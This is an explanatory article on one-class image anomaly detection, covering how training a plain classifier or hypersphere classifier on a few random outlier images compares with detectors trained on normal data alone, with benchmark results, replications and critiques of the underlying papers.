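# How a few random images improve one-class image anomaly detection

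## Why anomaly detectors were trained on normal data alone

Anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether an input differs from a given collection of normal data. Banks use it on card payments, security teams on network traffic, doctors on medical images and manufacturers on photographs of their products. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". The definition doesn't specify how an anomaly must deviate, so if the normal data are photographs of cats, a dog, a teapot and a blank frame are all anomalies.

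Anomalies can be anything, so most researchers trained detectors without them. They modelled the normal data and flagged whatever fitted the model badly. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Franks and colleagues (2020) reported that an ordinary classifier, trained to tell one class of photographs from just 64 random other images, beat the specialised detectors on a benchmark made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called the result surprising, and it conflicts with a good argument for training on normal data alone.

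### The one-vs-rest benchmark and the AUC

Researchers rarely have many real anomalies to test on, so they use classes from labelled datasets instead. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. In a one-vs-rest benchmark, the experimenter chooses one class as normal, such as airplanes, and trains a detector only on images of that class. The other nine classes appear only at test time, as anomalies. The experimenter repeats this with each class as the normal one and averages the scores. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, built a harder version called ImageNet-30 from 30 ImageNet classes, with one class as normal and the other 29 as anomalies.

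A detector gives every test image an anomaly score, and the usual measure of success is the AUC, short for "area under the ROC curve". Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, give its plain meaning: the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input. Suppose airplanes are normal and a detector scores five test images like this:

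| Test image | Status | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | anomaly | 0.9 |
| Frog | anomaly | 0.6 |
| Airplane A | normal | 0.4 |
| Ship | anomaly | 0.3 |
| Airplane B | normal | 0.1 |

The anomaly scores higher than the airplane in five of the six possible pairs. The exception is the ship, which scores lower than airplane A. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

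An AUC below 50% means that anomalies tend to get lower scores than normal images. In the results that Ruff and colleagues list, support vector data description (SVDD), an older method that fits a sphere around the normal data, reaches only 40.9% on CIFAR-10 when automobiles are normal. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 to estimate how probable an image is, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The AUC was 15.8%, because the model rated the house numbers as *more* probable than the kind of images it was trained on. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUC on that test but lower it on others, since the same model had an AUC of 100% against pure Gaussian noise.

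The AUC does not depend on an alarm threshold or on how rare anomalies are, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms for every true one.

### Outlier exposure and three families of detector

Although nobody can collect in advance all the anomalies a detector will encounter, millions of images that are not airplanes are easy to download. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed training on such images, a method they called outlier exposure (OE). The auxiliary images must not overlap with the test anomalies, so for CIFAR-10 the researchers used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets.

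Outlier exposure keeps the model's ordinary training objective and adds a second term that penalises the model for treating an outlier as familiar. For a classifier with ten known classes, this term pushes the output on outliers towards equal probability for all ten. This raised the average AUC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 89.3% to 97.8% on kinds of anomaly absent from its training. The experiments often used about 1% of the 80 million images, and cutting the supply to 50,000 made almost no difference.

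Ruff and colleagues sort detectors into three families, according to what they do with such outliers:

- **Normal data only.** Deep SVDD, for instance, trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point, and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score. Self-supervised detectors instead train a network to recognise how someone has transformed a normal image (rotated it, say, or shifted it), and treat uncertain answers on a new image as a sign that it is anomalous.
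- **One-class methods with added outliers.** These still gather the normal data around a point, but also push the outliers away from it. The group's own example is the hypersphere classifier (HSC).
- **Plain classifiers.** Here the normal images are one class, the outliers are the other, and the network minimises binary cross-entropy (BCE), the standard loss for telling two classes apart.

The group's papers call the one-class methods with outliers "unsupervised OE" and the plain classifiers "supervised OE". The names are a little confusing, because both train on the same images with the same labels. HSC differs from a plain classifier in the shape of the region it treats as normal. Both networks turn an image into a vector z, and both can use the same cross-entropy loss. The plain classifier computes the probability of "normal" from a linear function of z, so its normal region is everything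 on one side of a flat boundary. HSC uses exp(−‖z‖²), which equals 1 at the origin and falls in every direction, so its normal region is a ball. A vector far from all the training vectors may well lie on the normal side of the flat boundary, although it always lies outside the ball.

### The case against learning from examples

The traditional view can be written as an argument with three premises:

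1. Normal data are concentrated and anomalies are not, so no sample of anomalies represents the rest.
2. A classifier learns only to separate the normal data from the outliers in its training set, and may label everything else normal.
3. Deep networks need thousands of examples to learn a class.

*Therefore*, a classifier trained on normal data and a few random outliers should be a poor anomaly detector.

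The premise about concentration is almost a definition. The review by Ruff and colleagues defines an anomaly as a point x where the probability density of the normal data, p(x), falls below some threshold. Detection is feasible only if the region above the threshold is small, which researchers call the concentration assumption. Everything outside that region is anomalous, and anomalies need not have anything else in common. The review allows for exceptions, such as the typical failure modes of industrial machines and known disorders in medicine, where a faithful model of the anomalies improves detection. The premise is therefore a default for when nothing is known about the anomalies, and any knowledge of them weakens it.

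*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) explains why a classifier recognises only anomalies similar to those in its training set. Classification relies on similar inputs belonging to the same class. This holds for normal data but not for anomalies, which need not resemble each other.

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Suppose a classifier is trained on the blood pressure of healthy patients and of patients with high blood pressure, then tested on someone whose pressure is far too low. The best possible classifier compares the density of healthy patients at that pressure with the density of known sick ones, and labels the patient normal if the ratio is large enough. Very low pressure is rare among healthy patients, but even rarer among those with high blood pressure.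 If the two densities were, say, 0.001 and 0.000001, the ratio would be 1,000 and the classifier would label the patient normal. More training data of the same kind would not help, because even the best possible classifier for that data makes this error. The paper's remedy is to mix uniformly random artificial anomalies with the known ones, so that the density of anomalies is not close to zero anywhere.

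The premise about sample size is the weakest of the three. Ruff and colleagues cite it as common wisdom in deep learning, a rule of thumb about how much data a network needs to characterize a class. But a detector may only have to learn what distinguishes the normal class from outliers, without characterizing the outliers themselves.

A two-dimensional drawing in the 2020 paper illustrates the worry about classifiers. It appears again in the group's extension of that paper, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022). Each input is a point on a plane. In the "ideal" setting, the training outliers fully represent the anomalies to come, and both a plain classifier and a one-class method learn a sensible normal region. In the "skewed" setting, the outliers are not representative. The one-class method still learns a compact region around the normal points, but the plain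 classifier's region generalises badly. For example, if all the training outliers lie to the right of the normal points, a vertical line between the two groups classifies every training point correctly. Everything to the left of that line then counts as normal, including large areas that contained no normal data.

Liznerski and colleagues name three conditions that produce the skewed setting: too few outliers to cover the space, data with many dimensions, and outliers that cluster together. A few dozen random photographs meet at least the first two. The drawing therefore implies that training with them should fail, but it succeeded. They present the drawing as a "deceptively reasonable intuition", true of the toy data but misleading for deep networks on photographs.

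Experiments in 2019 also supported the traditional view. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with outlier exposure had a mean AUC of 87.3%, while their self-supervised detector reached 90.1% without any outliers. They also reported that self-supervised detectors did far better than the classifier on ImageNet-30, even though the classifier's outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

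### Classifying against noise

Earlier, however, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) had accepted in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that anomalies are not concentrated, but proved that anomaly detection is still a classification problem.

Their construction starts with a reference distribution μ, which the user chooses. Let h(x) be the density of the normal data relative to μ, so that h(x) is large where normal data are much more common than draws from μ. An input is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, for some threshold ρ. Now label the normal data +1, label random draws from μ −1, and mix the two so that a share s = 1/(1+ρ) of the points is normal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at x carries the label +1 is

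s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

This is greater than one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s, and (1 − s)/s equals ρ. The best classifier for separating the normal data from the reference draws therefore has the same boundary as the ideal anomaly detector. Steinwart and colleagues also showed that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error if and only if its normal regions approach the true one. Later work, including *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024), applies the same equivalence to neural networks.

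When nothing is known about the anomalies, the natural choice for μ is uniform noise, which consists of random points spread evenly over the whole space. This also solves the blood-pressure problem, since some of the noise lands on the low readings. Steinwart and colleagues tested this choice on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer. They summarised each hour in 12 numbers and trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate 4,000 of those hours from 10,000 random points. It did much better than a one-class support vector machine at nearly every threshold, though they warned that the comparison may have been unfair to the one-class method, which does not use a reference distribution.

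Noise can more or less fill a space with 12 dimensions. Splitting each dimension in half gives 2¹² = 4,096 cells, so 10,000 points average two or three per cell. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Splitting each of those dimensions in half gives 2³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 925 digits, and any conceivable training set would reach only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

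The noise samples that one can generate in practice are also too easy to recognise. Almost every random point in image space looks like television static, and a network can tell static from a photograph without learning anything about airplanes. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when they made outliers by adding noise to images. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new anomalies.

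But Steinwart and colleagues stressed that uniform noise is only one option for μ, and that the choice of μ and ρ is part of the definition of an anomaly. If μ is the distribution of photographs on the web, an image counts as normal when it is sufficiently more typical of airplane pictures than of photographs in general. Outlier exposure with a plain classifier can be read as this construction with web photographs in place of noise. Steinwart and colleagues also objected to judging anomaly detectors by how well they solve a classification problem with hidden labels, because the score then depends on how well the assumed μ and ρ suit that problem. One-vs-rest benchmarks are open to much the same complaint. With airplanes as the normal class, the score partly reflects how well random web photographs stand in for nine kinds of animal and vehicle.

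In principle, then, classification was always a legitimate way to detect anomalies. The practical dispute is over which outliers to use and how many, and the theory helps little with either question. Its guarantees apply in the limit of unlimited data, so they don't imply that a few dozen photographs would be enough. Steinwart and colleagues also warned that the guarantees hold only when the artificial samples really come from μ and the classifier is suitably adjusted, and that other ways of choosing the samples may lead to bad results.

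## The experiment: a plain classifier and a few random images

The theory doesn't determine how many outliers a classifier needs, so Ruff and colleagues measured it. They trained the same network on the same images with several losses, then reduced the number of outliers step by step to a single photograph.

### Three losses for one network

Write φ(x) for the vector that the network computes from an image x. Deep SVDD minimises the average squared distance from a fixed centre c over the n normal images:

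(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

One weakness of the formula is that a network can get a loss of zero by mapping every image to c, which leaves it unable to detect anomalies.

HSC and the plain classifier (BCE) use cross-entropy. Let l(z) be the probability of "normal" that the network assigns to an image with vector z. A normal image costs −log l(z) and an outlier costs −log(1 − l(z)), so a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. Only the choice of l differs:

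- **BCE:** l(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b))), where training also sets the weights w and the offset b.
- **HSC:** l(z) = exp(−‖z‖²), which makes the origin the centre.

With the HSC formula, the cost of a normal image is simply its squared distance from the centre, ‖z‖². The cost of an outlier is −log(1 − exp(−‖z‖²)). Some values:

| Squared distance from the centre | Cost if the image is normal | Cost if it is an outlier |
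|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.018 |

An outlier near the centre adds a large loss, while one at a squared distance of 4 adds almost none, so training concentrates on the outliers that the network still places near the normal data. An outlier exactly at the centre would have an infinite loss, which rules out the useless solution of mapping everything there. With no outliers, the HSC loss reduces to Deep SVDD with c = 0. After training, both methods use the squared distance as the anomaly score.

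The plain classifier has no centre. Suppose z has two components, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so that only the first component matters. If the normal training images lie near (2, 0) and the outliers near (−2, 0), a typical normal image gets a probability of 0.88. A new image at (50, 0), far from everything in the training set, gets a probability of almost 1, so the classifier rates it as more normal than the normal data. HSC would give the same vector an anomaly score of 2,500.

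HSC's ball is a region of vectors, however, and detection depends on which images the network maps into it. Ruff and colleagues wrote that they chose the ball to "enforce" a compact normal region among the inputs. In the extended paper, Liznerski and colleagues changed this to "encourage", a more accurate word. If the network ignores some property of an image, images that differ only in that property get the same vector, however large the difference, and some of them may look nothing like the normal data. The loss penalises the network for mapping such images into the ball only when they are among the training outliers.

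The group also tried other functions of distance in HSC. The best was the pseudo-Huber function, √(‖z‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly than the squared distance when ‖z‖ is large, so a few stray normal images have less influence. On CIFAR-10 it raised HSC's AUC from 94.5% to 96.1%. With the squared distance, HSC would have been more than a percentage point behind BCE, instead of almost level with it as in the main results.

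### What "one outlier" means in training

For CIFAR-10, Ruff and colleagues used a small network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. For ImageNet-30, they used the same wide residual network as *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, the 2019 paper that introduced the benchmark. On each dataset, they used the same network for every loss they implemented, so differences between those losses' results are not due to the architecture.

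They also kept the earlier work's outlier collections, 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-22K for ImageNet-30. They removed the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet dataset from ImageNet-22K. These include all 30 classes of ImageNet-30, so no test anomaly in that benchmark belongs to a class that the network saw as an outlier.

Every training batch contained 128 normal images and 128 outliers. When fewer than 128 outliers were available, the program repeated them to fill the batch. It also altered the images at random by changing their colours, cropping them, flipping them left to right and adding pixel noise.

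Using fewer outliers reduces the number of photographs someone has to collect, but not the number of training examples. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, and each network trains for 200 passes through them, so it draws an outlier about a million times. A network with one outlier therefore trains on roughly a million altered copies of one photograph. With 64 outliers, it trains on each more than 15,000 times.

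Random alteration helps even when outliers are plentiful. In the group's CIFAR-10 tests with the full outlier collection, it raised the AUC of the pseudo-Huber version of HSC from 91.8% to 96.1%. The differences between HSC and BCE in the full-data results on these two benchmarks are all much smaller.

### Results with all the outliers

The table gives the mean AUC, in percent, over all the classes of each benchmark. GT+ is what later papers call the 2019 self-supervised detector. CSI, a stronger self-supervised detector from 2020, learns to map mildly altered versions of an image close together, and to map other images and heavily distorted versions further away. Deep SAD is the predecessor of HSC, and the focal-loss classifier is a variant of BCE that gives less weight to easy examples. The figures for GT+ and CSI, and the Deep SVDD figure for CIFAR-10, come from the literature.

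| Method | Trained with outliers? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | no | 64.8 | 61.1 |
| GT+ | no | 90.1 | 85.7 |
| CSI | no | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GT+ with outliers | yes | 95.6 | – |
| Deep SAD | yes | 94.5 | 96.7 |
| HSC | yes | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Focal-loss classifier | yes | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| Plain classifier (BCE) | yes | 96.1 | 97.7 |

On CIFAR-10 the plain classifier beats GT+ with outliers, the best earlier method, by only half a point, though even matching it is surprising. The gap is large on ImageNet-30, where GT+ wrongly ranks a random anomaly as more normal than a random normal image in 14.3% of pairs, compared with 2.3% for the plain classifier.

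The differences between BCE and HSC are tiny but fairly consistent. BCE has the higher AUC for 24 of the 30 ImageNet classes, HSC for three, and they tie on the other three. The normal class affects AUC much more than the choice between BCE and HSC does. BCE reaches 99.9% when ambulances are the normal class and 92.2% when toasters are.

The table above differs from the group's own tables only in how it treats the 85.7% for GT+. Ruff and colleagues listed that result among the methods trained with outliers. Liznerski and colleagues did the same, and gave 84.8% as the result without outliers. Both numbers come from *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, where teaching the network to recognise resized images as well raised the result from 84.8% to 85.7%. Among its ImageNet-30 methods, that paper labels only the classifier as using outlier exposure.

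This looks like a clerical slip, but it affects what the ImageNet-30 result means. The comparison includes no self-supervised detector trained with outliers. Outliers raised GT+ from 90.1% to 95.6% on CIFAR-10, and would probably have improved it on ImageNet-30 too. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that training CSI with outliers might improve on their one-class results, but leave this to future work. The experiment therefore shows that a plain classifier trained with outliers beats the best specialised detectors trained without them, and matches the one-class methods trained with them. It does not show whether the classifier would beat a self-supervised detector trained with the same outliers on ImageNet-30.

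*Critical Review for One-class Classification* (2024) argues more broadly that one-class classification, strictly speaking, means learning from a single class. Outlier exposure adds a second class and pre-trained models add many more, so their scores should not be ranked with those of methods that use only one class. The review found that the top nine methods on a public "one-class CIFAR-10" leaderboard all used data from other classes.

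This objection seems right about leaderboards, but it does not count against the 2020 paper's main claim, which is about whether the restriction to one class is worth keeping. Someone who wants to detect anomalies and can download photographs for free has little reason to follow that restriction.

### Results with few outliers

The group then varied the number of outliers in powers of two, from one image up to the most that training could use without repeating any. Each point on the CIFAR-10 curve is an average over 100 trained networks (ten classes with ten random seeds each), and each point on the ImageNet-30 curve is an average over 150 (30 classes with five seeds each).

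With very few outliers, HSC does better than the plain classifier, BCE. Liznerski and colleagues report that BCE overtakes HSC at 8 outlier images on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on both ImageNet-30 and CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. The old worry about classifiers is therefore correct only below a few dozen outliers, where a loss that gathers the normal data around a point helps. With more outliers, the choice of loss hardly matters.

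Ruff and colleagues' plain classifier beat every earlier method on ImageNet-30 using only 64 random outliers. The outlier collection has about 21,000 classes, so 64 images can represent at most 0.3% of them. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was competitive with the detectors trained on normal data alone when it used 128 outliers.

In the 2022 paper, the classifier needs about 256 outlier images to beat the best competitor on ImageNet-30, up from 64 in the 2020 paper. The classifier had not become worse, but the best competitor was now CSI, with an AUC of 91.6%, instead of GT+, with 85.7%. Because the classifier's AUC rises with the number of outliers, the two thresholds imply that its AUC with 64 outliers is between 85.7% and about 91.6%, well below the 97.7% it reaches with the full collection.

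Ruff and colleagues published the first version of their paper in May 2020, and CSI came out later that year. But they revised the paper for a workshop in July 2021 and still described GT+ as the state of the art, so 256 is the better number to quote. Neither GT+ nor CSI used outliers, so the thresholds measure how many random photographs a plain classifier needs to make up for lacking a specialised method.

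Both thresholds are for randomly chosen images. The 2022 paper's figure of 79.3% is for a single outlier that the group found by searching for the image that gave the best test score.

### The classifier that scored 56.1%

In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, a classifier trained with the focal loss did worse than self-supervised detectors. Its AUC on ImageNet-30 was 56.1%, barely better than chance. Ruff and colleagues trained a focal-loss classifier with the same network and outlier collection and got 97.5%. On CIFAR-10, the first classifier got 87.3% and theirs got 95.8%.

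The result is surprising largely because of this discrepancy. If the 2019 baseline had scored above 90%, researchers would not have concluded that self-supervised detectors were far better than classifiers on ImageNet-30.

Ruff and colleagues could not explain the low score. The focal loss multiplies the usual loss on an example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, so easy examples count for less. At γ = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy. The group varied γ and found that it made little difference, so the focal loss is unlikely to be the cause. Network size is also an unlikely cause, since their CIFAR-10 network was simple and the ImageNet-30 network was the same.

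They suggest that the 2019 experiment may not have balanced normal images and outliers in each batch. This is plausible but incomplete. A classifier trained mostly on outliers tends to label everything an outlier, but a uniform shift in scores leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. The imbalance could affect the AUC only if it damaged what the network learned about the normal class, perhaps because each batch contained too few normal images.

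The cause remains unknown, and the two groups' setups also differed in other ways, such as the optimisers and learning-rate schedules they used on CIFAR-10. The public repository for *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* contains the ImageNet-30 data and "some code", and Ruff and colleagues say that the code for this experiment is not public.

### Replications

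Ruff and colleagues published their code, with scripts for every experiment in the paper, so other researchers can check the results. The extended paper is not an independent check, because the same group wrote it. The full-data results for HSC and BCE on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 have identical per-class averages and standard deviations in both papers, so they evidently come from the same runs.

The per-class table for ImageNet-30 also has an oddity that a rerun could clear up. When volcanoes are the normal class, the focal-loss classifier scores 91.6% and the plain classifier 99.4%. When parking meters are the normal class, the focal-loss classifier scores 99.3% and the plain classifier 94.7%. Such large differences are strange because the two losses are nearly the same. But if you sort each column from lowest to highest, the scores match to within about 0.7 points at every rank. The most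 likely explanation is that the columns list the classes in different orders. That would not change the averages, but it makes the scores for individual classes less trustworthy.

The closest thing to an independent replication is of a related method, FCDD. Liznerski, Ruff and others developed FCDD as a version of HSC that maps which parts of an image look anomalous. Bertoldo and Decencière (2022), in *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, reran FCDD experiments using the original code. Their results matched the published ones to within half a point for every class on CIFAR-10, and to within one point on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

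They could not complete the ImageNet experiment. Getting access to the data took about a month, the required 2011 release of ImageNet-22K was no longer on the official website, and the compressed files came to 1.2 terabytes. Once they had the data, their graphics card had too little memory for the original settings. Anyone who wants to check the 64-image result faces some of the same obstacles, since the 2020 code uses the same release.

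Their report does include one test with few anomalies. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects, they compared training on artificial blobs of colour with training on one real example of each type of defect, which meant one to eight images. The real examples consistently improved detection of defective regions. But they showed the same types of defect as the test images, with the defective pixels marked, so the result is only weak evidence about random photographs.

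The reproducibility report supports the group's code and the HSC family of methods on small images with many outliers. It did not test the plain classifier, ImageNet-30 or the effect of using fewer outliers. No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the experiments with few outliers.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) nevertheless built on the method in *AP-OOD*, adapting the HSC loss to text. Their detector computes a distance d between a passage and the training data, and takes exp(−d²) as the probability that the passage is of a familiar kind. They argue that detectors should be able to work with small sets of outliers because large and varied ones are not always available, for example when the input is in a less widely spoken language or when the anomalies are sounds of rare machine faults.

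## What makes an outlier image informative

If 64 random photographs are enough to train a good detector, each one must be very informative. Liznerski and colleagues tested the extreme case by training networks with a single outlier and searching for the photographs that helped most and least.

### The best and worst single images

The outlier collections contain far too many images to test one by one, so the group used an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 64 random images. For each image, the program trains a network on all the normal data plus that one outlier, and records the network's AUC on the test set. It then repeats three steps 50 times:

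1. Fill each of the 64 places by drawing three images from the current set and keeping the one with the highest AUC.
2. Swap about half of the images for similar ones. To replace an image, the program draws 10,000 others at random, finds the 50 closest in pixel values and picks one of those.
3. Train and test new networks for the new set.

To find the worst image, the program keeps the lowest AUC instead. One search, for one normal class, took more than 3,000 evaluations and nine days. To save time, the group trained each network for only 30 passes, left out most of the random alterations, and averaged only two runs per image. On ImageNet they used only 10 of the 30 classes as normal classes, but still tested each against the other 29.

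The table gives the mean AUC in percent.

| Single outlier | CIFAR-10, HSC | CIFAR-10, BCE | ImageNet, HSC | ImageNet, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 77.7 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Worst found | 43.3 | 31.6 | 39.2 | 26.3 |

An AUC of 26.3% means the classifier ranks almost three quarters of pairs of normal and anomalous images incorrectly. With dragonflies as the normal class, the classifier's AUC ranges from 13.6% to 84.8% depending on the choice of photograph.

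To see how one outlier could do so much damage, suppose ships are normal, most of them photographed on blue-grey water, and the only outlier is an even bluer picture of open sea. The network can separate the ships from the outlier by treating extra blue as anomalous. A brown horse is less blue than any ship, so it would then get a lower anomaly score than the ships, which is the failure the traditional argument predicts.

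HSC is less sensitive to the choice of outlier image, but the choice still matters. Without outliers, HSC reduces to Deep SVDD, which averages 59.7% on the same ten ImageNet classes. The best image adds about 20 points to that average and the worst removes about 20, so a badly chosen outlier can be worse than none, although the training settings differed.

The 79.3% in the paper's abstract comes from images that the evolutionary algorithm chose by their scores on the test set, which contains the anomalies that the detector is supposed to find. Nobody could choose an image this way in practice without already having labelled anomalies. Some of the chosen images probably also scored well by luck, since each score averages only two runs. The figures are best read as only rough bounds on what one image can do. On ImageNet, for example, BCE reached 77.8% when the group tried images purely at random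 and kept the best, which was higher than the evolutionary algorithm's result.

A single random image does much worse, though its AUC is only plotted, not given as a number. The paper reports that HSC needs about 32 random images to match one optimal image. Even 79.3% is well below the 91.6% that CSI reaches without any outliers, so "competitive", the word used in the paper's conclusion, is too generous.

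The best outlier images differ between HSC and BCE. With ships as the normal class, the best outliers for HSC are all brownish outdoor photographs, while the best for BCE include greenery, stylised text and a picture that is mostly sky. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that HSC already treats much of the image space as anomalous because it pulls the normal data together, so the most useful outliers resemble anomalies it would otherwise miss. BCE doesn't pull the normal data together in this way, and many different images can help it.

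### A single class of outliers

To test how varied the outliers have to be, the group took outliers for CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, and varied the number of classes from 1 to 100. The AUC rose with the number of classes, but even one class gave good results. For example, a plain classifier trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting images that weren't automobiles, although the test contained no beavers.

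BCE beat HSC even when the outliers came from a single class. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that variety matters less than one might expect, and that having many outliers is enough for BCE to overtake HSC. However, the 500 training images in a CIFAR-100 class can still look varied. Photographs of beavers, for example, differ in background, lighting, pose and colour. We therefore can't tell from this test what would happen with 500 nearly identical photographs.

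### Features at several scales

Ruff and colleagues proposed that so few images are enough because natural images have structure at several spatial scales, such as the overall layout of colours, the outlines of objects, and fine textures like fur or bark. Each outlier could therefore provide several examples of how an image can differ from the normal class, one or more at each scale.

They tested this by blurring the outliers, which removes fine detail and leaves the coarse structure. With 64 outliers on ImageNet-30, even slight blurring sharply reduced AUC, and with enough blurring HSC did better than BCE. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 with 128 outliers. They concluded that the usefulness of a few outliers is related to the multiscale structure of images.

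But the experiment has a confound. The group blurred only the outliers, so a network can separate them from the normal training images by sharpness alone, without learning anything about the normal class. At test time every image is sharp, so this cue is useless and the AUC falls. That would happen even if fine detail didn't help detect anomalies. Outliers made by adding noise to images have the same weakness.

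The 2022 experiments avoid this problem by filtering all the images, both in training and in testing. A low-pass filter keeps only the coarse structure, and a high-pass filter keeps mainly edges and fine detail. The low-pass filter was severe. On CIFAR-10 it kept a 4 × 4 block of frequency components out of 32 × 32, which leaves little more than a smear of colour. Liznerski and colleagues then searched again for the best single outlier under each filter:

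| Images | CIFAR-10, HSC | CIFAR-10, BCE | ImageNet, HSC | ImageNet, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 77.7 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Coarse structure only | 77.5 | 68.5 | 77.2 | 73.8 |
| Fine detail only | 68.8 | 66.4 | 75.0 | 77.3 |

Removing the fine detail lowers the score by at most 2.1 points. Removing the coarse structure lowers HSC's score on CIFAR-10 by 8.9 points but slightly raises BCE's score on ImageNet.

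An outlier can be useful through its coarse structure or its fine detail, so a modest version of the multiscale explanation still holds. The stronger claim, that a few outliers work because each combines several scales, has lost its main support. If the combination were essential, removing either the coarse structure or the fine detail should seriously harm detection.

The filter results don't fully refute the 2020 claim, because they cover only single images that the program selected by test score. Detection at 97% may depend on detail that isn't needed at 77%. The closest test of the claim is to filter all the images and use random outliers. The group ran this test with different numbers of outliers, but published the results only as graphs and drew no conclusion from them. The 2022 paper's introduction and conclusion don't repeat the multiscale explanation.

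A simpler explanation may be that each extra outlier rules out some accidental cues. Suppose all the ships share a property that 70% of random photographs lack, such as a pale background. With one random outlier, there is a 70% chance that the network can separate the training data by this property alone. With 64 outliers, the chance is 0.7⁶⁴, or about one in eight billion, so the network has to find something more specific to ships. This would explain why a few dozen outliers are much more reliable than one, but neither paper tests it, and the calculation exaggerates the effect because real networks can combine many weak cues.

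### Where random photographs help less

Random photographs are much less useful on some other benchmarks. The table gives mean AUCs from Liznerski and colleagues. HSC and BCE use the full outlier collections, and Deep SVDD uses no outliers.

| Benchmark | Deep SVDD | HSC | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30, one class normal | 61.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| ImageNet-30, all but one class normal | 49.7 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
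| CIFAR-10, all but one class normal | 52.2 | 84.8 | 86.6 |
| CUB (bird species) | 59.0 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 56.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| MVTec-AD (factory defects) | 64.0 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.8 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

**Many normal classes.** In the leave-one-class-out benchmark, nine CIFAR-10 classes are normal and the tenth is anomalous, the reverse of the usual test. Both methods need more outliers to do well here, and even with the full collection they score about ten points lower than usual. BCE does worst when deer are the anomaly, at 77.0%, probably because deer look more like the normal horses than like a random photograph, so learning to reject random photographs does little to separate deer from horses.

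On the digits of MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, BCE needs many outliers to be competitive, consistent with the old intuition about classifiers, while HSC does well with one. Ruff and colleagues attribute this to the lack of multiscale structure in such simple images. They also found that HSC beat BCE on MNIST with handwritten letters as outliers, regardless of how many classes of letters they used or how much they blurred them.

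However, HSC's success with one outlier doesn't show that the outlier is informative, because Deep SVDD scores 95.8% on MNIST without any (the paper's main table lists 97.6%, but the per-class scores in the paper average 95.8%). Pulling the normal data together is nearly enough by itself. For some items of clothing, adding outliers and using a plain classifier lowers the score. With ankle boots as the normal class, BCE scores 89.8% even with the full collection of outliers, while Deep SVDD scores 98.2% without any.

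**Textures and defects.** On DTD, a collection of 47 kinds of texture, and on MVTec-AD, the number of random photographs makes little difference. On MVTec-AD, HSC reaches about 70% and BCE 66%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method that uses a pre-trained network. BCE scores lower than Deep SVDD without outliers on 8 of the 15 products and materials, but it scores much higher on some others, such as floor tiles (95.5% against 63.7%). These are averages of only two runs, and some scores vary widely between runs, so the four-point gap between HSC and BCE is weak evidence that HSC is better here.

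A screw with a damaged thread looks almost exactly like an intact screw and nothing like a web photograph of a cat. The results on defects are poor because a network can separate screws from web photographs without using the shape of the thread, so its training doesn't require it to learn what an intact thread looks like.

### Filling the gaps with noise

Lau and colleagues call the weakness behind several of these failures "false negative modeling". Their example was the classifier that labels a patient's very low blood pressure as normal.

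The proposed remedy, adding uniform noise labelled as anomalous, corrects the error. If blood pressure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the noise has a density of 1 everywhere. Suppose the earlier densities are still 0.001 for healthy patients and 0.000001 for known sick ones. If half of the training anomalies are now noise, the combined density of anomalies is about 0.5. The ratio of normal to anomalous density falls from 1,000 to 0.002, and the classifier correctly labels the patient anomalous.

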